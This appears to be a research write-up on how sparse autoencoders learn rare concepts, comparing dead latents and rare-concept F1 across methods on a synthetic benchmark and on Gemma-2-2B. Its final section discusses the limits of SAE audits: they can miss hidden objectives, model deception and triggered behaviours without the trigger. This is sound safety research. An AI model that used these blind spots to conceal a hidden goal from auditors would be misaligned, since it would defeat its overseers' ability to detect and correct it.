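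Adam only partly corrects the slow learning of rare concepts. It divides each gradient by a running estimate proportional to √ρ, where ρ is the concept's frequency. Since the gradient is proportional to ρ, the concept is learned at a rate proportional to √ρ. A concept 10,000 times rarer than another would take 100 times as long to learn with Adam, compared with 10,000 times as long with ordinary gradient descent. This calculation assumes that the right latents are already active. It also holds Adam's running estimate constant, so it leaves out the oversized updates that can kill a latent when it fires after a long inactive period.

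These results are about how quickly an SAE learns rare concepts, not whether the objective rewards learning them. An SAE trained with Adam could still learn a rare concept if it trained for long enough and the dictionary had room for it.

### Dead latents and rare concepts in the same test

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, using as many latents as the benchmark has concepts (16,384). They paired each concept with a latent and calculated F1 scores for the rarest quarter. Because they also counted the latents that never fired in a million test samples, their test is the most direct evidence on whether an SAE with few dead latents also covers rare concepts well.

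The rarest quarter contains 4,096 concepts. If every dead latent made the SAE miss one of these concepts and nothing else went wrong, the average score would be 1 − *D*/4,096, where *D* is the number of dead latents. The last column of the table gives this value. A score well below it means that dead latents can't directly account for the whole shortfall.

| Method | Dead latents | F1 on the rarest quarter | Lowest score that dead latents alone could cause |
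|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.3 | 0.952 | 1.00 |
| Matching pursuit | 2 | 0.824 | 1.00 |
| ReLU | 149 | 0.524 | 0.96 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 367 | 0.729 | 0.91 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 495 | 0.846 | 0.88 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 504 | 0.585 | 0.88 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 570 | 0.726 | 0.86 |
| BatchTopK | 1,672 | 0.298 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 5,159 | 0.405 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | 8,092 | 0.187 | 0 |

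The figures for the modified methods come from one training run each, and the other figures are averages of three runs. The mean-field method selects its active latents iteratively, as BeFOND does, but learns its dictionary with Adam.

Among the ten methods, the ones with fewer dead latents generally scored better on rare concepts (the rank correlation between dead latents and scores was −0.81). The three with the most dead latents had the three lowest scores. The standard JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had so many dead latents that these could in principle explain the entire loss.

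The relationship is much weaker among the seven methods with fewer than 600 dead latents, where the correlation is −0.46. The ReLU SAE had less than a third as many dead latents as the modified Matryoshka SAE but scored 0.524 on rare concepts, compared with 0.846. Dead latents could have lowered the ReLU score by at most 0.04, so nearly all of the gap had another cause. A tenth of the standard BatchTopK SAE's latents were dead, but even that many can't explain a score below 0.59 on their own. Dead latents might also do harm indirectly, by forcing the remaining latents to represent mixtures of concepts, but this could hardly explain the ReLU result, since more than 99% of its latents were alive.

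The modified methods, which include changes aimed at dead latents, raised the rare-concept score from 0.187 to 0.729 for JumpReLU, from 0.405 to 0.846 for Matryoshka and from 0.298 to 0.585 for BatchTopK. The modified JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs regularly reset dead latents to directions in the residual. The modified BatchTopK SAE let every latent fire on the input in the batch where its score was highest, as long as that score was positive. Reviving dead latents may not explain all of the gain, because the modified SAEs also used a different learning-rate schedule and a different number of active latents. The Matryoshka SAE, for example, went from 20 active latents per sample to 35, about the number of concepts in an average sample.

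BeFOND's advantage is similarly hard to attribute to the optimiser alone. Its closest comparison, the mean-field method, scored 0.726, but the two differ in more than how they learn the dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues also replaced BeFOND's natural gradient with an ordinary one. After 100,000 updates, these versions had not reached the rare-concept score of 0.280 that BeFOND reached after 1,000. However, the researchers tuned each version separately, and an ordinary ReLU SAE scored 0.524, so the versions without a natural gradient may just have been poor SAEs. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) applied a related correction to TopK SAEs that kept their normal encoders and also reported better dictionary learning. This is some evidence that the correction helps without BeFOND's other changes.

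The test also makes dead latents as harmful to coverage as possible, because it has exactly one latent per concept and every dead latent leaves some concept without a latent of its own. In a real dictionary, a revived latent might instead represent another fairly common concept. Dictionary size can also greatly affect how well a method works. Matching pursuit was second-best among the unmodified methods here at matching the true concepts' directions, but it matched them poorly in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests with 4,096 latents.

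In a separate comparison at that smaller size, Vafaii and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs had no dead latents, but their average similarity to the true concepts was only 0.60. BatchTopK SAEs had about 45 dead latents and a similarity of 0.73, while BeFOND had none and reached 0.81.

On the language model Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND made single latents better at detecting concepts. With 524,288 latents, its best single latent averaged 78.9% accuracy across 113 classification tasks, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens. After about 6 million tokens, BeFOND matched a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 8 billion. But these tasks don't focus on rare concepts, and 6 million tokens would contain only about six examples of a concept that appears once per million tokens. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK over the timed part of training.

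### Concepts that the training data doesn't contain

Choosing data works best when the auditor can name the subject, because nobody can build a seed set for an objective they don't suspect. Muhamed and colleagues suggest using specialised SAEs to detect deception, but a search for texts about deception would mostly return examples of people deceiving each other, not of the model deceiving someone.

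If a model acquired a hidden objective in later training, searching the original training text more carefully won't find examples of it. Even training Google DeepMind's SAEs on real chats closed only about half of the gap between them and a linear probe for harmful intent.

Tilted losses and natural gradients require examples of the concept, though the auditor doesn't have to name a subject. A training run of 50 million tokens has a 5% chance of containing a one-in-a-billion concept. If the concept never appears, no input has a high loss because of it, and the best dictionary for every batch is the same as if the concept didn't exist. To train a latent on a triggered behaviour, someone has to record the model's activations while it behaves that way, which usually means already having the trigger.
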